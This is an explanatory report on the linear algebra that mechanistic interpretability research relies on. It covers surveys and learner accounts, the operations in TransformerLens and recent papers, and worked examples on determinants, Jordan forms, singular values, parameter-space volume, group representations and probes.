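The closest surveys didn't ask researchers what linear algebra they use. *From Insights to Actions* (2024) surveyed roughly 140 people, 57 of them doctoral students, about how interpretability had affected research on language processing. *Position* (2026) asked 43 researchers and practitioners of explainability, the wider effort to make AI systems understandable, which kinds of method they used. Eighteen used models simple enough to interpret directly, and nine of those used no other kind of method. People can use most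 of the methods in that survey with a lot of linear algebra or very little, so the answers don't help a newcomer decide what to study.

### What held learners up

In *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, Kaieda (2026) describes working through part of ARENA's course alone. By this account, the interpretability chapter, including exercises with QK and OV matrices, requires enough linear algebra to explain in words what a dot product and a matrix product do, but no proofs. Kaieda could read the mathematics but often couldn't picture how einops or einsum rearranged an array. When Kaieda got stuck, it was usually because of an array's shape.

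Experienced programmers have the same trouble. *transformer_lens.ActivationCache*, a page in the documentation of the interpretability library TransformerLens, warns that keeping track of indexes and dimensions will be the biggest source of bugs. When GPT-2 small runs on one text of 10 tokens, the library stores each layer's queries as a 1 × 10 × 12 × 64 array, with positions before heads, but stores the attention weights as a 1 × 12 × 10 × 10 array, with heads before positions. Code that confuses the two axes will often stop with an error, because 10 and 12 differ, but on a text of 12 tokens it may run and return wrong numbers.

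Kaieda counts keeping track of tensor shapes as separate from mathematics, while Nanda and Smith include knowing which spaces a matrix maps between in linear algebra. Another learner who had the same difficulty with shapes might report that the mathematics was too hard.

Kaieda also worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked it about anything unclear. The account therefore shows how much linear algebra someone needed with a tutor always available, which is probably normal for newcomers now.

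*ARENA learning experience*, an undated blog post, breaks down 42.7 hours of self-study, 5 of which went to the introduction to interpretability. The author found parts of that introduction hard and skipped some exercises, but doesn't say whether mathematics was the obstacle. The author also skipped an exercise on ray tracing as too advanced to be necessary. Ray tracing draws a scene by calculating where rays of light meet surfaces, and finding where a ray meets a triangle means solving three linear equations. The author may therefore have skipped some of the most traditional linear algebra in the course, and still got as far as reverse-engineering induction heads.

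At the end of ARENA's second round, in mid-2023, the organisers asked participants about their experience. O'Rourke and McDougall report that participants had mostly hoped to learn about transformers, interpretability tools such as probes and TransformerLens, training on many machines, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. None of the common answers was a mathematical topic. Participants gave the chapter on transformers and interpretability a median score of 9 out of 10 for intellectual challenge.

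But ARENA had asked applicants to that round for relatively strong maths skills, and people who already knew linear algebra had no reason to name it as something they hoped to learn. Also, only 16 people answered the questions about careers.

All these accounts come from people who finished a course or were still working on one. Someone who quit because the linear algebra was too hard is unlikely to have written a blog post about it, and an exit survey doesn't reach people who were never admitted. The accounts are decent evidence that modest linear algebra can be enough, but we can't use them to estimate how often people need more.

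### What an expert takes for granted

In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda explained that the sines and cosines in the modular addition network were a group representation, a way of writing symmetries as matrices. A follow-up project found a more general version of the algorithm in networks trained on other groups, such as permutations. Neither of Nanda's lists for newcomers mentions group representations, so in at least this one project his own work used more algebra than he asks newcomers to learn.

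Nanda finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge around 2020. People with that training often stop noticing when they use it, so they can underestimate how much beginners don't know. His judgement still deserves weight because he has mentored dozens of people and seen where they struggled.

The interview also hints that many readers struggle with the field's own linear algebra. Nanda said that most people don't understand "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", the source of the QK and OV matrices. Several had told him that the paper made no sense to them until they listened to his three-hour walkthrough, in which he talked and drew on a laptop. Three hours is too short to learn a whole linear algebra course, so the obstacle was more likely the way the paper applies matrices to transformers than a theorem they hadn't learned.

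### What the software computes

Software is a useful check on what researchers say they use, because programmers tend to automate what they do often. Version 3 of TransformerLens, released in April 2026, works with about 9,000 models, according to *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026). The documentation pages *transformer_lens.FactoredMatrix*, *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* and *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter* cover most of the library's linear algebra.

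| Operation | What researchers use it for in TransformerLens |
|---|---|
| Adding vectors | Splitting the residual stream into what each head, MLP or neuron wrote |
| Dot products | Scoring each of those parts against a token, or against the difference between two tokens |
| Projection | Removing the all-ones direction from weights that write to the stream |
| Matrix products | Building QK and OV matrices, and turning the stream into token scores partway through the model |
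| Frobenius norm | Measuring the size of a matrix, for example in composition scores |
| SVD | Finding the singular vectors of OV and MLP matrices |
| Eigenvalues | Analysing low-rank products such as the OV matrix |

A composition score measures how strongly a later head uses what an earlier one writes. In Elhage and colleagues' version, it is the norm of the product of the two heads' matrices, divided by the product of their norms. For example, if the earlier head's OV matrix has rows (3, 6) and (1, 2) and the later head's has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), then the later matrix times the earlier one has rows (3, 6) and (0, 0), and the score is √45 / (√50 × 1), or about 0.95.

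Determinants and canonical forms don't appear in these parts of the documentation. For determinants, this is weaker evidence of disuse than it seems. The FactoredMatrix tool is for large matrices of low rank, whose determinants are always zero, so nobody would write a function to compute them.

The library also does mathematics that its users never see. When a user asks for the eigenvalues of an OV matrix, the library computes them from the much smaller matrix formed by multiplying the factors in reverse order. The documentation includes the proof: if BA sends v to kv, then AB sends Av to A(BAv) = k(Av). The library also computes the Frobenius norm from singular values, so users can't easily repeat the mistake that Elhage and colleagues made, and don't need to know about it.

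Earlier versions of TransformerLens changed a model's weights by default when loading it. One change subtracted the average of the final matrix's rows, one per token, from each row. Suppose a vocabulary has only two tokens, "Mary" with the row (1, 1) and "John" with the row (1, −1). The average row is (1, 0), so subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). For a final vector of (2, 1), the logits change from 3 and 1 to 1 and −1. Their difference is still 2, so the probabilities stay the same.

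The TransformerLens migration guide explains that in version 3, researchers who load a model the new way get the original weights unless they ask for the old processing. A researcher who repeats an old analysis of single logits might now get a value of 3 where a colleague got 1. To work out why, the researcher needs some understanding of how the library used to process the weights.

The mathematics that a tool hides can still cause problems. According to the documentation, the tool for singular vectors is numerically unstable and can give different results on different devices. Nearly equal singular values are one likely reason. A newcomer who knows only which command to type might interpret the words it produces without realizing that another computer could produce different ones.

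The other main library, nnsight, provides less evidence of what researchers use. It lets them read, change and save values inside a model as it runs, and compute gradients. Version 0.8.4 appeared in November 2026. Its introduction lists no linear algebra routines of its own. Users write ordinary PyTorch code, and NDIF, which runs large models remotely for them, describes the library as supporting all fundamental PyTorch operations. PyTorch can compute a determinant with a single command, so nnsight's feature list can't show whether its users compute them.

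### Ten recent papers

Published papers also provide evidence of which methods researchers use. The ten works in the table below date from 2025 and 2026 and use different methods, but they aren't a random sample. Four came from searches for SVD, attention-head matrices and TransformerLens, so the table favours those tools. Two of these are the studies of singular vectors by Ahmad and colleagues and Franco and colleagues. The third, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026), applies SVD to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The fourth, a 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, covers QK attributions, which divide an attention score among pairs of features, one at each position.

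The other six represent steering, neurons, lenses, interference and parameter decomposition. No paper in the table is mainly about linear probes, although Nanda wants every newcomer to be able to code a probe.

A "yes" means that a tool is part of the central method. Projection means measuring or removing the part of a vector that lies along a direction. Matrix products count only if they go beyond those needed to run the model. SVD also counts as a change of basis, because it supplies new perpendicular axes. A tool marked with a dash may still be mentioned in an appendix.

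| Work | Method | Projection | Change of basis | Matrix products | SVD or PCA | Eigenvalues | Determinants | Canonical forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt | Adding learned steering vectors | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tigges and colleagues | Switching neurons off | yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Shone and Dunlap | Reading what neurons write | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
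| Gurnee and colleagues | Jacobian lens | yes | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Turner and colleagues | Interference between features | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Braun and colleagues | Splitting weights into rank-1 terms | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Transformer Circuits Thread | QK attributions | – | – | yes | – | – | – | – |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Pruning singular directions | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
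| Franco and colleagues | Singular vectors of QK matrices | yes | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |
| *From Weights to Concepts* | Singular vectors of CLIP's weights | – | yes | yes | yes | – | – | – |

Eight of the ten papers use matrix products and five use projection. All three that use SVD came from searches that favoured it, so the table can't show how common SVD is. The eigenvalue column is empty partly because of labelling, since SVD is itself built on eigenvalues, and partly by chance. "Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers" uses spectral analysis and could easily have been one of the ten.

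The two empty columns on the right are consistent with the evidence from the software, but ten papers are too few to show that a tool is rare. Even if 20% of all interpretability papers used determinants, a random sample of ten would include no such papers about 11% of the time.

Papers can also depend on ideas that their calculations never use. In another 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers wanted to train simpler attention heads by penalising the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of each head's QK and OV matrices. Computing this norm directly takes a lot of computation. They noted that penalising the sum of the squared entries of the two thin matrices that multiply to form each QK or OV matrix has the same minima and takes much less computation.

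In the simplest case, each matrix holds one number. If q × k must equal 6, then q² + k² is 37 when the numbers are 1 and 6, and reaches its minimum of 12 when both are √6. That minimum is twice the product's only singular value, 6. Code for this penalty only squares and adds numbers, so a search for SVD would find nothing. But someone who had never heard of singular values could hardly have thought of the penalty or explained why it works.

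*Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD*, which is teaching material, is a milder example. It recommends thinking of a matrix's norm, trace (the sum of its diagonal entries) and determinant as properties of the map rather than as arithmetic on a table of numbers. It uses the determinant to explain how to understand matrices, though none of the ten methods computes one.

### A count and a survey that would settle it

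A good count would start from a random sample of papers. *Position* shows one way to do this at scale. It used a language model to answer a fixed list of questions about conference papers on explainability, and found that about 19% of the relevant papers at three large machine-learning conferences involved mechanistic interpretability, compared with 27% at a language conference and 8% at a vision conference. A sample should cover all of these conferences, because researchers who work on images may favour different tools from those who work on text.

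A random sample of about 300 papers would be enough to draw some conclusions about rarely used tools. If 1% of all papers used determinants, a sample of that size would include none of those papers only about 5% of the time.

The language model would have to read the code as well as the text, and humans would have to check some of its answers, because researchers use mathematical terms loosely. In mathematics, a projection is a map that has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice. But *From Weights to Concepts* uses "projecting" for moving singular vectors into the space that CLIP's images and texts share, and the documentation of TransformerLens uses "project" for multiplying the residual stream by the final matrix. In GPT-2 small, that multiplication turns 768 numbers into 50,257, so it can't be applied twice, but a simple search for the word would still count it.

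Even a perfect count would miss ideas that researchers use only in their thinking, so a survey would have to ask about them. It could give researchers a fixed list of tools and ask how they used each one in their most recent project: to derive something, by calling a function that used it, only to understand something, or not at all. Asking about one recent project would make experts less likely to overlook what they know. A few short exercises, such as predicting the rank of a matrix product, would also help, because people who use an idea automatically may not report it.

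The sample would have to include rejected programme applicants and people who left the field. ARENA's organisers planned in 2023 to contact former participants after about six months, and a follow-up like that could include a question about mathematics. Larson also planned an open-ended survey of TransformerLens users. Adding the list of tools to that survey would take almost no effort, but the survey would reach only people who already use the library.

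Recordings of researchers at work could fill some of the remaining gap. Nanda has filmed himself working on problems because papers show only a polished result, and in 2023 he had another 16 hours of recordings to upload. Someone could note every linear algebra idea that comes up in them, including in failed attempts. But these recordings show one unusually well-trained researcher, so similar recordings of beginners would be more useful.

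None of this would establish what a newcomer needs, since researchers may use a tool they could have done without, or struggle because they never learned one that would have helped. A course could test this by randomly assigning some participants to an extra week of linear algebra while the others start on the exercises. Comparing the two groups' mistakes and projects a few months later would give better evidence than anything available now.

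## Why do determinants, canonical forms and abstract theory rarely come up, and when do they?

First university courses in linear algebra spend many hours on calculations that interpretability researchers leave to software or never do. Rutgers University's *Math 250* has 24 class days. The first three cover systems of linear equations, which students solve by Gaussian elimination, subtracting multiples of one equation from another until each unknown is easy to read off. Determinants take two days. Eigenvalues take three, spent partly on the characteristic equation, which uses a determinant to find them. Orthogonal projections get one day, change of basis shares a day with the dimension of a vector space, and SVD shares the last day with quadratic forms.

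UC Riverside's *Syllabus for Math 31* likewise lists its first eight lectures under linear systems and Gaussian elimination. Binghamton University's *Math 304-06* covered determinants but did not test their connection with volume, the part most likely to help someone in interpretability.

Introductory courses often omit SVD. UT Austin's *Advanced Linear Algebra* calls it "possibly the most important result in linear algebra" but too advanced for an introductory undergraduate course. MIT's one-semester course, however, gets roughly as far as SVD, according to Stenger's (2022) review of Gilbert Strang's textbook *Linear Algebra for Everyone*. The University of Georgia tells instructors that its applied course should certainly cover it. Southern Utah University's *Applied Linear Algebra* (2026), which emphasises data science and machine learning, lists SVD and least squares among its main topics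 but not determinants.

Students usually don't meet Jordan form until a second course. Advice on teaching linear algebra is changing. *The Linear Algebra Curriculum Study Group (LACSG 2.0) Recommendations* (Stewart, Axler and colleagues, 2022) recommends that students take linear algebra earlier and without calculus first, and that universities pay attention to industry's needs and develop second courses. For now, a newcomer who has passed a first course has probably computed many determinants but may never have seen SVD, which Nanda put first among his checks in 2025.

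### What a determinant reveals about a weight matrix

Only square matrices have determinants, and most of the matrices in GPT-2 small are not square. Each head's OV and QK matrices are square, but their low rank makes their determinants zero, so determinants can't help a researcher tell heads apart.

A researcher could instead multiply the factors of the OV matrix in the other order and take the determinant of the resulting 64 × 64 matrix. This determinant is usually nonzero, and equals the product of the OV matrix's nonzero eigenvalues. But negative signs can cancel in a product. Suppose one head's 64 nonzero eigenvalues are all 1, so it copies, and another's are all −1, so it deletes. Both determinants are 1, because 64 is even. The sums of the eigenvalues, 64 and −64, distinguish the two heads, and Elhage and colleagues' copying score uses sums.

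The sign of a determinant is easy to misread. It shows whether a map reverses orientation, as turning over a sheet of paper would. *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler* (Udell, 2023), a set of notes on a popular textbook, originally stated that a determinant is negative when a map flips all the vectors. A reader, Erik Jenner, pointed out that the map from v to −v flips every vector and has determinant (−1)ⁿ in n dimensions. In the plane, this map is a half-turn, which leaves the paper the same way up, so its determinant is positive.

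The size of a determinant is also hard to interpret in high dimensions. Multiplying every vector by 0.9 is a mild operation that can be undone by dividing by 0.9, but in 768 dimensions its determinant is 0.9⁷⁶⁸, or about 7 × 10⁻³⁶. Multiplying by 1.1 instead gives about 6 × 10³¹. With 0.8 the determinant is about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁵, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so a program that tested for invertibility by checking whether the determinant is zero would wrongly report that the operation can't be undone. A matrix can also nearly flatten a direction without having a small determinant. The matrix with rows (1000, 0) and (0, 0.001) has determinant 1, like a rotation, although it shrinks one direction by a factor of 1000.

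Programmers who need a large determinant usually compute its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. For 0.9 times the 768 × 768 identity matrix, the natural logarithm of the determinant is 768 × ln 0.9, or about −80.9.

### The argument over teaching determinants

Determinants have critics within mathematics as well. *Down with Determinants!* (Axler, 1994) calls them "difficult, non-intuitive, and often defined without motivation" and rebuilds most of the theory of an undergraduate course without them.

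His main example is the proof that every square matrix of complex numbers has an eigenvalue. The usual proof subtracts an unknown λ from each diagonal entry and sets the determinant equal to zero. For the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the determinant is (3 − λ)(5 − λ), so the eigenvalues are 3 and 5.

Axler's proof applies the matrix repeatedly to any nonzero vector, which shows where an eigenvector comes from in a way the determinant calculation doesn't. Take v = (1, 1). Then Mv = (3, 9) and M²v = (9, 57). Three vectors in a plane can't be independent, and here M²v − 8Mv + 15v = 0. The polynomial z² − 8z + 15 factors into (z − 3)(z − 5), so applying M − 5 to v and then M − 3 to the result gives zero. Applying M − 5 means multiplying by M and subtracting five times the original vector, which turns v into (−2, 4). Since M − 3 turns (−2, 4) into zero, M must triple it, so (−2, 4) is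 an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. In n dimensions the same argument needs n + 1 vectors.

Axler also argued that determinants are useless for numerical work. Cramer's rule, which uses determinants to solve linear equations, is impractical even for ten equations in ten unknowns, and programs that compute eigenvalues don't use determinants. He quoted the numerical analyst Henry Thacher, who could hardly imagine needing the value of a determinant, since its size doesn't show how sensitive a matrix is to errors or how accurate a solution is.

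Axler kept determinants only for changing variables in integrals over several dimensions, where the formula uses the factor by which a map scales volume. He defined the determinant as the product of the eigenvalues, counting repeats, and then proved that its absolute value is that factor.

Knill (2007), who was running a linear algebra course at Harvard, replied that Axler's alternative had not caught on, and listed reasons to keep determinants. Determinants give explicit formulas for inverses, which help show how an error depends on a parameter. They link eigenvalues directly to the vectors that a matrix sends to zero. They also define signed volume and orientation, and physicists use them constantly.

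The disagreement is mostly about the order of teaching. Axler wrote his textbook for a second course, whose students have usually seen determinants already. For interpretability, the useful part of Knill's list is the geometry, because it explains why a zero determinant means that information is lost and why applying one map after another multiplies their volume factors. Someone can learn this without practising expanding 4 × 4 determinants by hand.

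### Why a tiny change can destroy a Jordan form

The Jordan form is useful in proofs, but it can change completely when an entry changes slightly.

The matrix B with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) sends (x, y) to (2y, 0). Both eigenvalues are 0, and the only eigenvectors lie along (1, 0). In the basis (2, 0) and (0, 1), B takes its Jordan form, a single block with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Its singular values are 2 and 0.

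Now change the lower-left entry of B from 0 to 0.0002.

| | Original B | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues | 0 and 0 | 0.02 and −0.02 |
| Independent eigenvectors | one, (1, 0) | two, (1, 0.01) and (1, −0.01) |
| Canonical form | a Jordan block | diagonal |
| Singular values | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0.0002 |

The eigenvalues moved 100 times as far as the entry did, and the Jordan block disappeared. The new eigenvectors form a basis, but it is a bad one for calculation because they are nearly parallel. Writing (0, 1) in terms of them takes 50 times one minus 50 times the other, so a small error in either eigenvector becomes a large error in the result.

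The eigenvalues of larger Jordan blocks are even more sensitive to small changes. A 64 × 64 matrix with ones just above the diagonal and zeros everywhere else has 0 as its only eigenvalue. If its bottom-left entry is changed to 10⁻¹⁰, its eigenvalues become the 64 different 64th roots of 10⁻¹⁰, each with absolute value about 0.70. The singular values barely change, since 63 of them stay at 1 and the other goes from 0 to 10⁻¹⁰.

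Higham's *Singular Value Inequalities* (2021) gives the theorem behind this contrast: adding a matrix E to another matrix moves each singular value by at most the largest singular value of E. However, Netlib's *Conditioning* notes that a singular value smaller than the possible error may have no correct digits. In the example, a researcher who knew the entries only to within 0.0002 couldn't tell whether the rank was 1 or 2, but would know that one direction mattered about 10,000 times as much as the other.

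MathWorks' *The Jordan Canonical Form Just Doesn't Compute* (2018), a column Cleve Moler first published in 1994, explains why MATLAB, the numerical software he created, avoids Jordan forms. In one example, all five eigenvalues of a 5 × 5 integer matrix are zero, but changing a single entry from −69 to −70 makes them all different, with one at about −10.6. MATLAB uses other methods for the same problems, including the Schur form, which makes the matrix triangular by changing to an orthonormal basis. Axler, too, thinks a triangular form can replace the Jordan form in many of its traditional uses.

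Petkov and Konstantinov (2022), in *The numerical Jordan form*, discuss an algorithm for computing the Jordan form and argue against the "widespread negative opinion" of the idea. Such methods look for a nearby matrix that has a Jordan structure. That makes sense if there is reason to think errors have hidden a real structure, as when an engineer knows the equations of a machine. Nobody has such a reason for most weight matrices, whose entries come from noisy training and are often stored to only two or three significant digits.

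An OV matrix in GPT-2 small has one exactly repeated eigenvalue, since at least 704 of its 768 eigenvalues are zero by construction. This alone doesn't produce a Jordan block, because the head also sends at least 704 independent directions to zero. A block appears when the head writes along a direction that it doesn't read from. For example, a toy head with V equal to the row (0, 1) and O equal to the column (2, 0) reads the second entry of the residual stream and writes twice that number into the first, which it doesn't read.

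A head could usefully do this, for instance to move a name into the part of the stream from which later heads read names. Yet the matrix's eigenvalues are all zero, so an eigenvalue analysis would suggest that the head does nothing. SVD gives the input direction (0, 1), the output direction (1, 0) and the strength, 2. Researchers therefore have two reasons to prefer SVD for measured weights, unless they are asking specifically about copying. Singular values are stable, and SVD allows the input and output directions to differ.

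### Measuring volume in parameter space

Determinants come up when researchers measure volume in a model's parameter space. Each point in this space is a complete set of parameters, so GPT-2 small is one point in 124,439,808 dimensions. Other settings in a region around that point produce almost identical behaviour. According to the volume hypothesis, networks generalise well largely because simple solutions occupy more of the space, so training is more likely to find one.

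If a model has two parameters, and moving them by x and y from their trained values raises the loss by 4x² + y², the settings that raise it by less than 1 form an ellipse with half-widths 0.5 and 1. Its area is π × 0.5 × 1, or about 1.57. The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes how the loss curves. Here it has rows (8, 0) and (0, 2) and determinant 16, and the area equals 2π/√16. With n parameters, the volume of settings that raise the loss by less than t is proportional to tⁿᐟ²/√(det H), so its logarithm contains −½ log det H.

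The same determinant appears in the Laplace approximation, which statisticians use to estimate how well a type of model explains some data. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) states the formula and calls it "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks.

The formula fails when there are flat directions, along which the parameters can change without affecting the loss. If the loss in the example were just 4x², the Hessian would have rows (8, 0) and (0, 0). Its determinant would be zero, so the formula would divide by zero. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the determinant is zero at degenerate minima in general. Transformers have many flat directions. In each head of GPT-2 small, the redundancy between V and O accounts for 4,096, and the redundancy between Q and K accounts for another 4,096. The total over 144 heads is 1,179,648, not counting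 any that depend on the data.

### How singular learning theory replaces the determinant

*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explains what to use instead of the determinant. In the simplest case, only d′ of the d directions affect the model, and the loss rises by c₁w₁² + … along them. The volume of the region where the loss is within t of its minimum is then proportional to t^(d′/2) divided by the square root of the product of the c's. That product replaces the determinant and leaves out the flat directions, which don't affect the model.

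For a small tolerance t, the exponent of t affects the volume more than the curvature does. Suppose one model has one direction that matters, with c = 100, while another has two, each with c = 1. Ignoring constants, their volumes are √t/10 and t. At t = 10⁻⁶ these are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶, so the model with the sharper minimum has 100 times the volume. This is one reason to doubt the common idea that a minimum's flatness, measured by curvature, explains how well a network generalises.

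Most neural networks don't have even this simple form. A loss of (ab)², where a and b are weights, is zero along both axes, and every entry of its Hessian at the origin is zero. Within the square where a and b lie between −1 and 1, the region with a loss below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.224. Lowering the limit to 0.000001 reduces the area to 0.032, a factor of only 7, compared with a factor of 100 for a loss of a² + b².

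Singular learning theory measures this difference with the learning coefficient, the exponent λ when volume shrinks roughly as t^λ. The coefficient is 1 for a² + b² and ½ for (ab)², where an extra logarithmic factor means the volume shrinks by a factor of 7 instead of 10. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines a version for the neighbourhood of a single network. Murfet and colleagues regard 2λ as the only geometrically meaningful count of effective parameters, even though it needn't be a whole number.

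They also tested the Laplace approximation on very small networks, with five units per hidden layer. When they applied it to the last two layers, where they expected it to fail, its prediction errors were at least ten times as large as those of the other approximations they tried. This supports the theoretical objection, but we can't infer from networks this small how large the error would be in a language model.

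The general definition of λ requires much more than a determinant. Murfet and colleagues list Bayesian statistics, the theory of empirical processes and algebraic geometry (the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations) as prerequisites.

### Estimating a basin without its Hessian

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, wanted the volume itself, not only the rate at which it shrinks. Their method doesn't compute the determinant of a Hessian:

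1. Start from the trained parameters and choose a random direction.
2. Move along it until the model's predictions differ from the original ones by a set amount. They measured the difference by KL divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions, and usually stopped at 0.01.
3. Raise the distance to the power n, the number of parameters, average over many directions, and multiply by a constant.

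In two dimensions this means averaging πr² over all directions, where r is the distance to the edge, and for the ellipse above it gives exactly 1.57. In millions of dimensions the estimate is typically millions of orders of magnitude too small. Nearly every random direction has some component along a steep one, so the walk ends early, and random sampling almost never picks the few directions that contribute most of the volume.

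Scherlis and Belrose improved the estimate by sampling flatter directions more often and correcting for the uneven sampling. This is equivalent to changing coordinates so that the region becomes rounder. For the ellipse, stretching x by √2 and shrinking y by √2 makes both half-widths 0.71, so the ellipse becomes a circle and every direction gives the same answer. The matrix for this change has determinant √2 × 1/√2 = 1, so the area is still 1.57. The argument requires the determinant to be 1, and a reader can follow it only if they know that the determinant measures how the change scales volume.

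For large networks they used a diagonal matrix, whose determinant is the product of its diagonal entries. They built it from the gradient sizes that Adam, a common training algorithm, records for each parameter. To their surprise, diagonal matrices worked much better than the full Hessian in a network of 4,810 parameters.

Flat directions could still make the volume infinite. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value. Scherlis and Belrose therefore weighted the space by the normal distribution used to draw the starting parameters, which makes the total finite. A log-determinant does appear when they convert a volume into a description length, the amount of information needed to specify the network. The formula includes ½ log det Σ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the starting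 distribution. Σ is diagonal, so this term is half the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries.

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance of drawing a network equivalent to Pythia 31M, a small language model, from its starting distribution at about one in 10^360,000,000. This probability, or volume, shrank as the model trained. In an image model, training for bad performance on some held-out data produced a smaller volume than normal training, as the volume hypothesis predicts. Scherlis and Belrose say they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes. They hope such estimates could eventually help detect hidden behaviour such as backdoors.

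Their volumes also shrank with the tolerance at about the rate tⁿᐟ², as they would if there were no flat directions. Researchers who measure learning coefficients find lower exponents. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that the difference comes from comparing predictions instead of losses, or from weighting by a normal distribution. Until someone separates these explanations, the result isn't good evidence that the determinant formula works.

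### Networks that learn group operations

A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as rotations or rearrangements of objects. A representation assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two of the matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation.

In Nanda's modular addition network, each number a corresponds to a rotation by the angle aθ, so adding two numbers corresponds to multiplying their rotation matrices. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which is 2cos φ for a rotation by φ. The network's score for an answer c is cos((a + b − c)θ), and is therefore half the trace of the product of the matrices for a and b and the inverse of the matrix for c.

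Written this way, the algorithm no longer depends on addition. For example, each of the six ways to rearrange three objects corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix if the objects sit at the ends of three arrows 120° apart in the plane. Moving each object to the next position rotates the plane by 120°, and exchanging two objects reflects it. The trace is 2 for the identity, −1 for each of the two rotations and 0 for each of the three reflections. Because the trace is largest for the identity, the algorithm can again use it to identify the correct answer.

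*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports this kind of algorithm in networks trained on several groups, and treats the trigonometric version as a special case. The algorithm is built from irreducible representations, or irreps, which can't be split into smaller independent ones. The paper tested whether different networks learn the same mechanisms. They learned the same general method, but training runs differed in which irreps the network used, how many it used, and the order in which it learned them.

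*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) disputes the explanation. The networks it studied learned to combine rearrangements of five or six objects. The team noticed early on that the activations concentrated on particular irreps, but concluded that the networks used cosets.

Sorting the 120 rearrangements of five objects by where object 1 ends up gives five sets of 24, each of which is a coset. If one rearrangement sends object 1 to position 3, and the next sends whatever is in position 3 to position 2, then the combination sends object 1 to position 2. Enough facts of this kind determine the combined rearrangement, and none of them requires multiplying representation matrices.

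The two explanations are hard to tell apart because any quantity that depends only on where object 1 goes is a combination of just two irreps, a constant and one made of 4 × 4 matrices. Activations concentrated on a few irreps therefore fit both explanations, and to choose between them researchers must change the activations and see which explanation predicts the effect. The coset team concluded that a proposed mechanism is only a theory until someone has tested it thoroughly. Work to reconcile the two explanations continued in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024).

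Representation theory supplied a good hypothesis here, and few people would have thought of either explanation without knowing some group theory. But researchers trained these small networks on tasks with a known group structure. Someone who studies how a language model refuses requests has no obvious group to start from.

### Probes, steering vectors and dual spaces

Abstract courses prove theorems about vector spaces made of polynomials, functions or complex numbers. Interpretability seldom needs this generality because activations are finite lists of real numbers, but dual spaces are one abstract topic that does come up.

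The dual of a vector space is the set of linear functions from its vectors to numbers. A steering vector is a vector, while a linear probe is a member of the dual, since it turns an activation into a score. Code stores both as lists of numbers, so it is easy to treat them as interchangeable. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that they change differently when the coordinates change. Under the shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y), the probe (0.6, 0.8) must become (0.6, 0.2) to keep giving the same scores, but a steering vector with the same numbers becomes (1.4, 0.8), as an activation would. In general, if a matrix A transforms the vectors, the inverse transpose of A transforms the probes.

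Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting probes into vectors that gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates is the one that sends every probe to zero. An inner product, such as the dot product, defines lengths and angles. It also provides a way to convert probes into vectors, but the results are consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve the inner product. Yao and colleagues want researchers to state which lengths and angles a conclusion depends on, but they don't object to using probes as steering vectors.

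This matters most for the queries and keys of an attention head, because the redundancy between Q and K lets the angles between keys change without changing any attention score. A researcher who finds that two keys are perpendicular has therefore learned about one way of storing the model, not about what the model does.

The vectors at the end of a model have the same ambiguity. For example, if the final vector after the last normalisation is (2, 1), and the final matrix's rows for "Mary" and "John" are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 3 and 1. If we apply the shear to the rows and its inverse transpose to the final vector, the rows become (2, 1) and (0, −1), the vector becomes (2, −1), and the scores are still 3 and 1. But the two rows, which were perpendicular, now have a dot product of −1.

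In 2024 Park and colleagues proposed choosing among these coordinate systems with a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, are perpendicular. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes how this inner product combines three meanings of "linear representation", based on differences between words, on probes and on steering. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains the central step, which uses the inner product to convert a direction among the token rows into a direction among the final vectors.

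In Park and colleagues' concrete version, a researcher computes the covariance matrix of all the token rows and multiplies a direction by the inverse of that matrix. Suppose the matrix has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0.5), the difference between feminine and masculine words is (1, 1), and the difference between French and English words is (4, −1). Multiplying the gender direction by the inverse gives (0.5, 2). Adding this to the final vector raises feminine words over masculine ones by 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 and changes the balance between French and English by 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 0. Adding (1, 1) itself would have raised French words over English ones by 4 − 1 = 3.

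*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a change of coordinates to express the same idea, applying a matrix A to the token rows and its inverse transpose to the final vectors. In the example, A has rows (0.71, 0) and (0, 1.41). The two word differences become (0.71, 1.41) and (2.83, −1.41), which are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product.

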